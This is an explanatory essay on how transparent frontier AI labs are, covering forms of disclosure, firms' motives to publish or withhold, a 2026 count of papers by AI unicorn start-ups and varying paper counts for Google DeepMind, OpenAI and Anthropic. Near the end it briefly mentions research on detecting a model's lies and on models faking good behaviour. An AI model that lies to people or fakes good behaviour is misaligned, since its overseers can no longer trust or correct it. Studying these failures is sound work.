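# How transparent frontier AI labs are: disclosure, selective publication and the limits of counting papers

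## What AI developers can disclose, and why they publish or withhold

Frontier AI developers are companies that train some of the most capable AI models of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. These developers know much that outsiders do not, including what data went into a model, how the model behaved in tests, where its safeguards failed, and which methods produced the latest gains. Transparency is the extent to which outsiders can learn and check what matters about a developer's models and conduct. Disclosure is any release of information to outsiders.

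No developer discloses everything. Most practice selective publication, publishing some results and withholding others based on rules or interests that readers may not see. Scientific papers are the easiest disclosures to count because databases already list them by author and employer, so people often use a company's publication count to measure its openness.

For about a decade, counting papers was a reasonable way to judge how transparent an AI lab was. Semafor reported in 2024 that technology companies had recruited academics by offering higher pay and promising that they could keep publishing. After the release of ChatGPT, the leading firms began asking employees to keep their results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers.

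### Forms of disclosure

Developers release information in at least eleven forms, and most of them rarely or never enter a publication count.

| Form | What it usually reveals | Who can check it | In a publication count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed paper | A method or finding, with experiments | Reviewers beforehand, other researchers afterwards | Yes |
| Preprint (a paper posted before or without review) | The same | Any reader with the means to repeat the work | In some counts |
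| Technical report (a developer's own account of a model) | Design, training and test scores, in as much detail as the developer likes | Anyone with access to the model, for the scores only | Only if posted as a preprint |
| System card (a report on tests, risks and safeguards, usually issued at release) | Dangerous abilities, misbehaviour, protective measures | Outside testers to whom the developer gives access | Rarely |
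| Blog post | Anything from an advertisement to full research results | Depends on the data and code that come with it | Rarely |
| Code | How a method or test runs | Programmers with suitable hardware | No |
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | The model's behaviour and internal workings | Anyone with enough computing power | No |
| Data documentation | Sources and filtering of training data | Few people, unless the data are public | Only if written up as a paper |
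| Incident report | What went wrong and what the developer changed | Affected parties, sometimes a regulator | No |
| Safety policy | Which tests the developer promises, and what results would make it stop | Anyone who can observe its later conduct | No |
| Investor filing | Revenue, spending, legal and business risks | Auditors and securities regulators | No |

Even a company's paper count can vary widely with the database used, because AI researchers often prefer conferences and online archives to journals. Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, point out that Scopus focuses mainly on peer-reviewed journal articles, while the Microsoft Academic Graph also includes conference proceedings, book chapters and patents.

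*I, Google* (Yue, 2023) describes a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and collaborators at Google on distillation, a technique for cutting the memory and computation a model needs while keeping its performance. The conference they submitted it to rejected it, and it remains a preprint, but by May 2023 it had more than 14,000 citations. A count restricted to peer-reviewed work omits it from Google's total.

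In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected papers from the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, plus preprints whose first author listed one of the three as an employer. They found 80 papers on safe AI development from between January 2022 and July 2024. An earlier version had missed some relevant papers because of faulty code. Their method also leaves out research that companies share publicly in forms other than papers, a gap they acknowledge could be significant.

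Paper counts omit system cards and released model weights, but these forms of disclosure also have weaknesses. A system card may be the only public account of how a model performed in tests for dangerous capabilities, yet most readers cannot check the results independently. Released weights allow far more testing, but they do not show how the developer made the model. Most models that commentators call open source include the final weights but not the data or source code, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025).

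### Four questions to ask of a disclosure

The value of any disclosure depends on what it covers, how detailed it is, when it was made, and whether outsiders can test it.

Paper totals are most misleading about which topics the research covers. Of the 80 safety papers that Delaney and colleagues found, 39% dealt with training models on human feedback and 24% with interpretability, the effort to translate a model's internal workings into concepts people understand. None dealt with techniques for limiting the harm a model could do if it had aims its developer did not intend. The companies may have done such work without publishing it, but outsiders in mid-2024 could not have learned of it from the companies' papers.

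In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. They looked for seven items: code, open datasets, the division of data into training and test sets, pseudocode, hardware, software versions and experimental setup. The share of empirical papers that supplied five or more of these rose from 8% in 2014 to 43% in 2024. The measure is crude, since a link to partial code scores the same as a complete repository, but the trend toward more detailed disclosure is clear.

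Timing matters because models are sold for only a short time. Customers and regulators can act on a system card published with the model, but a paper published a year later, after a successor has replaced the model, comes too late.

Whether outsiders can test a claim depends partly on how much detail is disclosed and partly on what they can access. Coakley and colleagues cite an earlier replication study that reproduced six of seven papers that shared both code and data, against five of fifteen that shared only data. Those samples are tiny, but the gap is in the expected direction. When a paper is about a closed model, outsiders cannot repeat the experiment even if the developer documents every step, because only the developer can run that version of the model.

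Suppose Lab A publishes 150 papers in a year and Lab B publishes four. Most of Lab A's papers deal with chip design, image compression and models it retired long ago. Only one covers the assistant it sells. That paper comes out ten months after launch, gives an average safety score without the test questions, and describes a version that nobody outside the lab can run. Lab B releases its assistant with a system card that lists each type of failure and the number of trials. It also posts the test questions that day and gives two universities access to repeat the tests. Despite publishing more papers, Lab A does worse on relevance, detail, timing and outside access. Its papers may well have done more for science, but the public learns very little about its product from them.

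### Why companies publish

Long before the AI boom, economists wondered why companies publish research, since publishing gives competitors the results for free. Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 164 studies in *Why do firms publish?* and sorted the incentives into five groups: access to outside knowledge, recruitment, patent strategy, reputation and commercial strategy.

There is strong evidence that firms publish to help them recruit. Rotolo and colleagues review a study of postdoctoral biologists looking for jobs, which found that science-minded firms offered lower wages. Its author concluded that "scientists pay to be scientists". Another study they review found that firms that restrict publishing have to pay more to compensate. For AI, Ahmed's *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research* used 200 million job posts and 1.1 million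 publications from US industry, and found that firms' recruitment efforts increased their AI publications, mostly in the fields where demand for staff had risen.

Apple's secrecy had made it hard to hire leading machine-learning researchers, and in 2017 the company launched a journal and let its staff present at major conferences, according to *Who owns artificial intelligence?* (Calvin and Leung, 2020). A rising publication count can therefore reflect competition for researchers, with no change in how much a company wants the public to know.

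Publishing can also improve a company's reputation. When a journal accepts a paper, investors, partners and customers can take the outside experts' approval as a sign of competence that they could not easily judge themselves. Safety research can bring a further benefit, because Delaney and colleagues expect companies with a good reputation for safety to attract customers and talent more easily. This also gives companies an incentive to favour publishing results that make them look careful.

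Companies also publish to spread their own technical standards and tools. Google gave away TensorFlow, a software library for machine learning, hoping that users would run it on Google's paid cloud service. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), whose title refers to general-purpose technologies, argues more generally that a firm has less to fear from rivals using its technology when the technology has a very wide range of applications and the firm can protect its advantage by specialising in some of them. Sometimes the aim is purely defensive. In 1994 the drug company Merck put data on human gene sequences in the public domain, which prevented others from claiming ownership and blocking its later drug development.

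### Why companies withhold

But publishing also helps rivals. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) studied 800,000 corporate publications from 1980 to 2015 and the patents that cited them. They treated a citation in the company's own patent as a sign that the company had used the research, and a citation in a competitor's patent as a sign that the competitor had. Firms produced more research when they used it themselves and less when rivals used it.

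A draft by Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020) sets out the reasoning as a model of two competing firms. Firm 0 chooses an amount of research, r₀, to maximise

v₀ = Π₀(d₀, d₁) − φ(r₀; λ)d₀ − γr₀

Here d₀ and d₁ are the two firms' innovation outputs, and Π₀ is firm 0's profit in the product market. Its cost per unit of innovation is φ, which falls as it does more research and as it gets better at using that research (λ). Each unit of research costs γ. The best choice satisfies

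(∂Π₀/∂d₁)(∂d₁/∂r₀) − d₀(∂φ/∂r₀) − γ = 0

The product in brackets is the profit that firm 0 loses because its research helps the rival innovate. The term with φ is the amount firm 0 saves because research makes its own innovation cheaper. Research is worth doing up to the point where this saving equals the lost profit plus γ. If the two firms' innovation decisions do not affect each other, more leakage always means less research. If they do, the effect in the model can go either way and has to be estimated from data.

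Arora and colleagues found that a company's research added less to its market value when rivals used it. At the sample average, 0.63 citations from the company's own patents offset the loss from one citation by a rival. They do not claim that these relationships are causal. According to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021), a company's patents were about as likely to cite its own science as a rival's in 1990, but twice as likely to cite a rival's by 2015.

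Applying the study to frontier AI developers requires some care because its sample consists of listed American manufacturing firms and it uses publications to measure research. In the study's model, a firm can stop leakage only by doing less research, but an AI developer can also use its research in its next AI model without publishing it. A falling publication count at an AI developer is therefore poor evidence that its research has slowed.

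Selection can also make the remaining papers look better. Coakley and colleagues found that academic papers were better documented than papers with at least one industry author until 2017, and less well documented from 2018 on. Over the whole period, the difference between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance. The industry share of papers fell after peaking in 2018–2021. One explanation they offer is that companies now submit work that no longer gives them a competitive edge, so they lose little by sharing the code. If so, conference papers could become more open even as the companies behind them disclose less.

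Developers also withhold research for reasons other than competition. A detailed account of a safeguard can help people who want to defeat it, and Delaney and colleagues note that some research on resisting attacks is safer unpublished for this reason. Liability also discourages disclosure, since anyone who later sues over a failure can use the developer's frank description of it. Writing a paper also takes staff time, and the people who could do it usually have the next model to build.

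Outsiders can rarely tell which of these motives decided a case. When OpenAI moved away from its early promise of openness, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever argued that open-sourcing AI was "just not wise". *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* recounts that other observers noticed OpenAI became secretive just as its models became economically useful. Both explanations may be true, and either would lead a lab to withhold many of the same things.

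### The transformer

The best-known case of a company giving away something valuable is Google's 2017 publication of the transformer, the neural network design that underlies today's language models. Earlier designs mostly processed text one word at a time, which made distant words hard to connect and training slow on modern chips. A transformer compares each word with every other word in the sentence at once, gives each pair an attention score, and uses the scores as weights to build a new representation of each word. In "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river", a high score between "bank" and "river" helps the network identify the bank as a riverbank.

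Eight researchers described the transformer design in a June 2017 paper, "Attention Is All You Need". That August, Uszkoreit (2017) explained it to a wider audience in *Transformer*, a post on Google's research blog, and reported that it translated better than earlier models and trained up to ten times faster. Google also released code that let anyone train a transformer with a few commands. A publication count records this disclosure as one paper, although it covered the central idea, gave enough detail to rebuild it, came within months and let anyone test it.

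OpenAI then built on the design, The Logic reported, and the "T" in ChatGPT stands for transformer. Ahmed and a fellow researcher, Mohamed Abdalla, commented on patents and payment in connection with a 2026 count of papers by billion-dollar AI start-ups. Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues (2024), the same eight people who wrote the transformer paper, are the inventors on a Google patent application, *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks*. Google also holds a patent on a "decoder-only" version of the transformer, the type that GPT models use, according to *Etienne Pot*, Patent Leaderboard's list of that inventor's patents.

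Google and DeepMind told a reporter that they hold patents "defensively". Calvin and Leung explain that a large portfolio lets a company threaten a countersuit if someone sues it. A patent used only this way earns no royalties and leaves competitors free to build on the published idea.

Google paid more than $2 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, one of eight co-authors on *Attention Is All You Need*, with part of the team from his start-up Character.ai. In June 2026 he announced that he was leaving for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Staff take their know-how with them when they leave, whether or not their employer publishes, which limits what secrecy can achieve.

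Google used the transformer in its own products too, and nobody knows how far the design would have come without outside researchers working on it, so publishing it was not clearly a mistake. Still, the decision appears to have changed minds inside the company. One researcher at Google DeepMind could not imagine the company releasing the transformer work today, according to a Financial Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

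### Choosing the peers

How open a developer looks depends heavily on which organisations it is compared with. Universities are the most demanding comparison on quantity, since academics still write the vast majority of AI papers. Developers do better on influence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the major US universities covered in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). Neither comparison is much help in judging what developers disclose about their products, because universities do not sell frontier models and have no equivalent failures or safeguards to report.

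Large technology companies such as Microsoft, Meta and Apple are commercially closer to frontier AI labs, but they also employ researchers in many fields unrelated to frontier models. This inflates their paper counts, so a fair comparison would have to adjust for size and subject. Developers that release their model weights nearly always allow much more outside testing than closed developers do, but a closed developer may publish a fuller safety report than a company that releases its weights with little explanation.

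For questions about risk, the right comparison for a frontier developer is probably other frontier developers. They build similar systems and face similar temptations to withhold information, so differences in what they disclose are more likely to reflect choices. The Foundation Model Transparency Index makes roughly this comparison by scoring developers on what they disclose about their models.

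A frontier developer's publishing record looks best next to those of AI start-ups. Many start-ups sell applications built on someone else's model and have little reason to run a research department, so even a modest publishing programme stands out among them.

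## A 2026 count of papers by billion-dollar AI start-ups

More than half of the world's billion-dollar AI start-ups have never led a scientific paper, according to a preprint that John Ioannidis and his co-authors posted on bioRxiv in July 2026. Ioannidis is a Stanford researcher who studies how science works. The preprint is titled "Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups", where a unicorn is a private company valued at more than one billion dollars. The journal Science covered the work under the headline "AI's top startups are barely publishing their research".

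OpenAI and Anthropic, which many readers of that headline will think of first, are among the most cited companies in the study. How far the result applies to frontier developers depends on which companies the team included and which papers it credited to them.

### How the researchers counted

The team began with 317 companies, which it took to be every AI unicorn that existed at some point between 1998 and 2025. The researchers then searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints by people at those companies, according to 许 (2026) in the China Science Daily article *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*.

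The researchers kept a paper only if someone from the company held a leading place in its author list, which they took as a sign that the company had contributed substantially. Science describes the rule as requiring a first or last author from the company, while 许 describes it as requiring a first or corresponding author. In many sciences, the first author did most of the work, the last author ran the group, and the corresponding author answers questions about the paper. The corresponding author is often also the first or last, so both versions would probably select most of the same papers, though they could differ on joint projects with universities.

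The rule can greatly change a company's total. Suppose two engineers from a start-up are the third and fourth of six authors on a university-led paper. The start-up gets no credit. If one of its employees is the first author of another paper and the other five authors are professors, it gets credit for the whole paper. An author-adjusted count, which credits an organisation only with its share of each paper's authors, would give the start-up a third of the first paper and a sixth of the second. Coakley and colleagues used a looser rule that requires only one industry author, so both papers would qualify.

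Ioannidis's rule suits his question, which is whether these companies do and report research of their own. But a company with no papers in the data may still have helped to write some, so the title of the China Science Daily article, which translates as "More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper", claims more than the evidence supports. The rule also works poorly for some of the largest AI projects, because when a lab lists hundreds of contributors alphabetically, or gives only the company's name as the author, the first and last places don't show who led the work.

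### A few companies wrote most of the papers

The search produced 2,077 publications. Of these, 1,389 had passed peer review and 688 were preprints. The average looks respectable:

2,077 papers ÷ 317 companies ≈ 6.6 papers per company

The median, however, is zero, because more than half of the 317 companies have no qualifying papers. At most 158 companies wrote all 2,077 papers, so those that published at all averaged at least 13 each. Hardly any company's output was close to the overall mean of six or seven papers.

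Citations are even more concentrated. The top 5% of companies, about 16 of them, received more than 90% of all citations, and OpenAI alone received almost 40%. The next most cited were the Chinese image-recognition company Megvii, the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, the self-driving companies Waymo and Momenta, Japan's Preferred Networks and, in seventh place, Anthropic.

Output was also uneven inside the companies. OpenAI has about 4,500 employees, but only eight people there had led five or more qualifying papers. That is fewer than one in 500, though the comparison makes OpenAI look more secretive than it should. Many employees work in sales, legal affairs or other jobs that involve no research, and many others joined too recently to have led five papers. The count also leaves out anyone who contributed to twenty papers but led only four.

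Still, the figure is a reason to be cautious about inferring a company's policy from its publication count. If a handful of people write most of a company's papers, the count can fall sharply when two or three of them leave, even if the company's policy hasn't changed. Those people may also publish on whatever interests them. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the industry papers still reaching conferences may be "essentially academic research conducted by researchers with academic backgrounds". Such papers may reveal little about the company's products, even if they are excellent.

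Ioannidis and his co-authors also found that the unicorns wrote only about one in every 1,000 AI papers published in 2025. This is probably the weakest of their numbers as evidence of secrecy. The rest came from universities, hospitals, public institutes and larger companies worldwide, and a few hundred start-ups would supply a small fraction even if their scientists published as often as professors do. Papers per researcher would be a fairer measure, but the team would need to know how many researchers each company employs, which private companies have no general duty to report.

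### The Theranos argument

Ioannidis's interest in start-ups that do not publish goes back to Theranos, a blood-testing company that investors valued at $10 billion in 2014. Theranos claimed that its machine, the Edison, could test for hundreds of diseases using a few drops of blood from a fingertip (Salon, *Why “stealth research” is the bane of scientific inquiry*, 2022). The press had covered the company admiringly, but when Ioannidis searched for its name in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, he found only two unrelated articles with Theranos employees among the authors (*Stealth research*, 2015).

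Ioannidis used the term "stealth research" for work that companies keep out of the peer-reviewed literature. He wrote that such research "creates total ambiguity about what evidence can be trusted". In 2015 he warned that outsiders could not tell whether Theranos's claims were true, though he did not show that any particular claim was false. The company's lawyers tried to persuade him to withdraw or soften the criticism, The Stanford Daily reported. His concern proved justified when investigators later established that Theranos had committed fraud.

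Ioannidis criticizes the AI unicorns on the same grounds. When a start-up claims that its system is accurate, safe or about to transform the search for new drugs, customers hear this from advertising, journalists from the company's staff, and investors from private presentations. A paper would state the claim in a fixed form, with the methods and results, and let independent experts look for mistakes. Without a paper or something like it, outsiders can't tell whether the claim is true. A high valuation doesn't help them, because investors may have relied on the same claims. Ioannidis finds the lack of publications especially hard to excuse in companies that say they are reshaping science. Other researchers told reporters that it also makes AI's energy use and safety harder to assess.

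In a 2019 study of 47 health-care unicorns, he and his colleagues had already answered the objections that young companies cannot spare the time and money for papers and that they need to protect their secrets. The researchers said they were not asking start-ups to spend excessive resources on papers, only that companies whose products affect patients should do more than marketing. On secrecy, Healthcare Dive quotes their reply that showing data privately to investors or regulators "cannot replace more open scrutiny by the scientific community", and that patents protect an invention even after its owner publishes the research.

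The reply about patents works better for drugs than for AI. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, pointed out that a pharmaceutical company can publish a finding and keep its exclusive rights under a patent, whereas an AI company often gains very little by revealing a technical advance. Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, cited the transformer as a warning, since nobody pays Google for it despite the company's patents. He told *Science* that a company's job is to make money, not to advance science.

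The earlier health study offers a rough check on this explanation. At least eight of its 47 companies (about 17%) had no published papers, compared with more than half of the AI companies. We would expect such a difference if patents make publishing safer in medicine. But the health study was small and searched PubMed. Companies that sell drugs or medical tests also often need published trials to persuade doctors and regulators, so patents may explain only part of the gap.

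Investors also seem to give start-ups little reason to publish. *Voice is the New Blood*, a study of start-ups that claim to detect illness from recordings of a person's voice, cites research finding that publications have no effect on a company's valuation. If so, a paper would take up staff time without helping a founder who needs to raise money this year.

### How far the comparison with Theranos holds

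Salon compared AI research to Theranos in 2022, four years before the unicorn study. The comparison fits some AI products much better than others. Patients could not tell from a Theranos printout whether their results were right, but anyone with an account can give a chatbot problems with known answers and count how many it gets right. Independent testers do this with each major model soon after its release, so a developer that made up claims about its model's general abilities would soon be caught.

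Many other claims resemble the Theranos ones. Customers cannot learn from using a chatbot what data the developer trained it on, how much electricity the training used, or what the model did in safety tests before the company modified it. A single user is also unlikely to notice a failure that happens once in a million conversations, while the developer can search its records for such failures. To assess claims like these, outsiders need the company to disclose information, in a paper or elsewhere.

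A company's failure to publish is also weak evidence of fraud. Theranos is famous because it collapsed, while companies that publish nothing and sell a product that works get little attention. Ioannidis himself thought in 2015 that the main motive for stealth research was to develop products and services rather than to report discoveries, as quoted in BioSpace's *JAMA Questions Theranos’s Approach to Science*. In an interview about the health study, he told MedCity News that there are legitimate reasons why peer-reviewed papers often lag behind unicorns' valuations.

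Papers also do not guarantee that outsiders learn what they most need to know. Intarcia Therapeutics, worth $5.5 billion, was the most valuable start-up in the health study and had published six papers on its main product, a diabetes treatment. When the US Food and Drug Administration rejected its manufacturing plan, the company did not explain whether or how it would address the agency's concerns. A publication count would rightly rank Intarcia above Theranos, but investors and patients could not learn from those six papers what had gone wrong at the factory. The totals in the health study were as uneven as in the AI one. Two companies, 23andMe and Adaptive Biotechnologies, wrote 196 of the 425 papers by companies that were still unicorns.

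Ioannidis's argument is probably strongest for companies that buy a model from someone else and sell it for a sensitive purpose. Suppose a start-up uses a general-purpose model to read medical scans. The model's developer may have published extensively on its average performance, but that doesn't show how often the start-up's product misses a tumour. Only the start-up has that data, and patients are the ones harmed if its claims are wrong. *Voice is the New Blood* describes a real case of this problem. Voice-analysis companies tend to have few regulatory filings, clinical trials or public datasets, so health systems struggle to judge whether their products work.

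### What counts as an AI unicorn

A common reply to the study is that most AI start-ups are not research organisations and so shouldn't be expected to publish papers. The strength of this objection depends on which companies are in the sample, because "AI unicorn" can be defined broadly. *There are 372 AI unicorns right now, according to PitchBook* (Garfinkle, 2025) describes a list from PitchBook, a company that tracks private investment. The ten most valuable companies on the list included OpenAI and Anthropic, but also the payments company Stripe, the design company Canva and Epic Games. PitchBook included any company developing technology that lets computers "autonomously learn, deduce and act" by using large datasets, a definition that covers a great many software companies.

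PitchBook counted 372 AI unicorns on a single date in March 2025. Ioannidis and his co-authors, using a separate list, found only 317 over 28 calendar years. The two lists must define the category differently, and a change of definition could greatly raise or lower the share of companies without papers.

Aditi Maliwal of Upfront Ventures, an investor whom Garfinkle interviewed, estimated that 60–70% of the AI unicorns getting funding apply AI to particular fields such as health care, defence and robotics. If the same proportion held among the 317, between 190 and 222 would be application companies, more than the 159 needed for a majority. Application companies alone could therefore account for every start-up without a paper, although some do research. Owkin, for example, which applies AI to medicine, is among the ten most cited companies in the study.

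A more informative analysis would separate companies that train their own large models from those that build on other people's, and report the share without papers in each group. If nearly all the model builders publish, the headline result would mostly reflect how investors use the word "AI". If a third of them have no papers, Ioannidis would have a much stronger case, because those companies have to do research and would be keeping all of it private.

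The sample also leaves out Google, Meta and Microsoft, because they are public companies and so cannot be unicorns. All three have published AI research on a very large scale for years, so leaving them out makes companies appear to publish less AI research than they do. The sample includes Waymo but not Google, even though both belong to the same parent company. Excluding Google also excludes Google DeepMind, so the study covers only two of the three best-known frontier developers.

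### What the count shows about OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic clearly do publish research. OpenAI ranks first in the sample for citations and Anthropic seventh, even though Anthropic was founded only in 2021 and has had less time to collect them than most of the companies above it. A reader who takes "AI's top startups" to mean the companies with the best-known models will be misled about both.

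The ranking also doesn't prove that the labs are open today, because citations accumulate over time. If OpenAI had stopped publishing at the end of 2022, its older papers would have kept gathering citations, and it could well have remained at the top in 2025. Its lead may owe a lot to years when it published more freely. Checking this would require sorting its papers by year and comparing them with the models it was selling at the time. The study also doesn't cover anything the labs did after the end of 2025.

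Citations also measure what other researchers found useful, which may have little to do with what the public needs to know. A frank account of how an assistant failed in use might get a dozen citations, when a training method can get thousands, and still matter far more to the people who rely on the assistant.

### Ghosh's reply

The most fundamental criticism of the study came from Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, who argued that it missed research published outside journals. He said that start-ups work much faster than universities and that peer review can take months or years. Many AI companies have therefore turned to what he calls the "blogification" of research. They announce a model in a blog post or technical report, with code or datasets, and submit nothing to a journal. Ioannidis and his co-authors did not track these releases.

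According to 许, Ghosh thinks the important question is whether a company releases enough code, data or model weights for others to verify its results independently and build on them, not whether it publishes in a journal or on a blog. He has a good case. A company that posts its model's weights, its test code and a ten-page explanation on its own website gives outsiders far more to check than one that publishes a conference paper with none of these. Ioannidis's team would count only the conference paper.

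The study's own rules partly support Ghosh. A third of the publications it includes are preprints, which reviewers may never have seen. If those count, it is hard to explain why a detailed report should count when a company uploads it to a preprint server but not when the company posts the same file on its own site.

Preprints still have practical advantages over company blog posts. A preprint server keeps dated versions, so readers can see the original claims and when they changed, whereas a company can rewrite or delete a blog post without telling anyone. Preprints also list authors whom other researchers can question, and they are easier to find ten years later because scholarly databases index them. Companies could easily fix most of this by depositing their reports in a public archive. Many do not, and their posts often mix results with advertising in ways a journal editor would object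 to.

Code and weights also leave gaps that only a written account can fill, such as how much electricity the training used or which warnings the company's staff raised before release. Because large models need expensive hardware, in practice only a fairly small number of people can use released weights to check the claims, and everyone else has to rely on them. Ghosh has an interest in recommending the release of models and datasets, because he works for a company whose business is hosting them, but his argument does not depend on that.

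A larger gap in the argument is that nobody has shown how many of the companies with no papers "blogify" anything. Ghosh's description of what many AI companies do is accurate for several prominent ones, but it may not fit those with no papers, some of which may publish only press releases. One could test this fairly easily by searching the websites and public code repositories of a random sample of 50 of these companies for anything that gives a method and results. If 40 had released such material, the study's picture of the industry would be badly wrong, whereas Ioannidis's conclusion would need only a small correction if five had.

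Some researchers doubt that more disclosure is always good. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that AI research can speed up the development of models that cause serious social and safety problems, whether companies publish it or keep it secret. Her concern applies to Ghosh's standard at least as much as to Ioannidis's, since someone who wants to misuse a model can usually do more with its weights than with a paper about it.

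Ghosh's standard is also the harder one for frontier developers to meet. OpenAI and Anthropic do well on citations, but they do not release the weights of their leading models, so even hundreds of papers a year might not meet it.

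## Google DeepMind: many papers, and what they leave out

The unicorn study left out Google DeepMind, which publishes far more papers than OpenAI or Anthropic. The size of the gap depends heavily on the counting rules. DeepMind has almost 16 times as many papers as Anthropic in one count and less than 3 times as many in another.

Google bought DeepMind, a British AI lab, in 2014. The lab became famous for AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, another of the company's AI groups, to form Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini family of AI models.

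### Three counts of the same labs

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* counts 969 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) from Google DeepMind between January 2020 and March 2025, compared with 64 from OpenAI and 62 from Anthropic. All three counts are author-adjusted, and DeepMind's includes the rest of Google.

The researchers used different sources for different labs. They found Google's papers in OpenAlex, an open research database, by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". OpenAlex has no papers from Anthropic and its coverage of OpenAI is patchy, so they added research from those two companies' websites. They counted all of this added research as generative AI research, including research reported in blog posts, but left out system cards.

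*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), an analysis on a personal website, used a program to collect what each lab lists online. It found 233 papers in DeepMind's publications index, 59 posts on OpenAI's blog and 86 on Anthropic's. Each item counts as one, regardless of its subject or how many outside co-authors it had.

Delaney and colleagues found 80 safety papers across the three labs combined. Their count excludes Google Brain papers from before the 2023 merger.

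| | *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* | Delaney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2020 to March 2025 | DeepMind 2023–2025, OpenAI 2016–2025, Anthropic 2021–2025 | January 2022 to July 2024 |
| Subject | Generative AI | Anything the lab lists | Technical safety |
| Credit for joint papers | Share of authors | Whole item | Whole paper |
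| Meaning of "DeepMind" | All of Google | DeepMind's own index | DeepMind, plus Google Brain from April 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 233 | 80 for all three labs |
| OpenAI | 64 | 59 | |
| Anthropic | 62 | 86 | |

Google (2025) advertised its own count of more than 300 research papers on "AI responsibility and safety topics", almost four times as many as Delaney and colleagues found at three companies combined. Both figures may be right, because "responsibility" covers much more than technical safety and Google's total is not limited to DeepMind.

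### Why the lead shrinks

The first two counts give very different pictures of DeepMind's lead over Anthropic:

969 ÷ 62 ≈ 15.6

233 ÷ 86 ≈ 2.7

OpenAI and Anthropic also change places. OpenAI is ahead by two papers in the first count and behind by 27 items in the second.

Part of the difference comes from the periods each count covers. DeepMind's index starts in 2023, so its 233 papers represent about three years of work, while Anthropic's 86 posts represent five. That is roughly 78 items a year against 17, or 4.5 to 1. In the first count, Google produced about 185 papers a year and Anthropic, founded in 2021, produced about 15, a ratio of nearly 13 to 1. Adjusting for time narrows the disagreement, but DeepMind's lead in the first count is still almost three times its lead in the second.

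Differences in subject cannot explain the rest of the gap. The website tally accepts DeepMind papers on any topic and gives full credit for joint work, and both rules should raise its total. The most likely explanation is that the larger count includes all of Google. Sifted cites an analysis of 2022 papers that treated the two as separate organisations and ranked Google above DeepMind, which had 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers. People who did not work at DeepMind at the time probably wrote a large share of the 969 papers.

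The reversal between OpenAI and Anthropic has less to do with dates. The website tally covered ten years of OpenAI's work and five of Anthropic's, which should have favored OpenAI. Its author suspects that OpenAI sets a higher bar for its blog. The other count also drew on OpenAlex and Delaney and colleagues' list of papers, so it could include OpenAI research that never had a blog post. The 64 to 62 result is effectively a tie, since a few missing papers could reverse it.

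At least one important OpenAI paper seems to be missing from the data, as *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* acknowledges. The 2022 paper described how researchers trained language models to follow instructions using human feedback, a method that helped make OpenAI's products popular. It had only OpenAI authors and about 13,000 citations, compared with the 17,709 recorded for the whole company. Adding it would raise OpenAI's publication count by one and its citations by almost three-quarters.

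### What else distorts the comparison

DeepMind works on biology, nuclear fusion and other sciences as well as Gemini. The science papers raise its total but don't describe how Gemini behaves, and OpenAI's 700 mathematics papers distort its count in the same way. Counting only papers that use terms such as "language model" excludes many science papers, but a paper about proteins could still be counted if its abstract mentioned a transformer.

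Joint authorship also distorts the website tally, which counts a paper written mostly by university researchers as a whole DeepMind paper. An author-adjusted count is fairer to the universities, but it does not measure effort either. The paper on AlphaFold2, the version of AlphaFold that led to a Nobel Prize, had 29 named authors, yet it counts as at most one paper, the same as a short experiment by two people. The adjusted figures are also less exact than they look. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* gives two author-adjusted totals for the five companies it studied, 1,527 and 1,272.

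Paper counts also need to be compared with staff numbers, which have grown at very different rates across the labs. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports estimates from Zeki Data, which tracks technical staff using public information. Research and engineering headcount has grown by about 27% a year at Google DeepMind, 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. Three years at those rates would double DeepMind's staff, multiply OpenAI's by almost eight and multiply Anthropic's by sixteen. If OpenAI published the same number of papers each year over that time, a simple count would show no change, even though papers per researcher would fall by nearly 90%.

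The website tally estimated what share of each lab's research concerns safety, using a language model to sort the titles. It showed a clear decline in Anthropic's share. But the tally missed a separate Anthropic site for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Posts on how to detect a model's lies, or stop it from faking good behaviour, appeared there and not on the main research page. Because the missing posts were largely about safety, leaving them out lowered Anthropic's measured share. The size of the error is unclear, so the decline may or may not be real.

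One critic of the tally argued that frontier labs rarely publish research that makes their language models more capable, but can publish a biology paper without helping a competitor. DeepMind does more science than the other two labs, so more of its papers are unrelated to Gemini or safety. This lowers safety's share of its publications, even if many of the people working on Gemini study safety. The tally's author had expected successful results to become public after a delay of perhaps six months. If the critic is right, many never do, and outsiders can't work out safety's true share of research even from a complete list of publications.

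### Few papers on products in use

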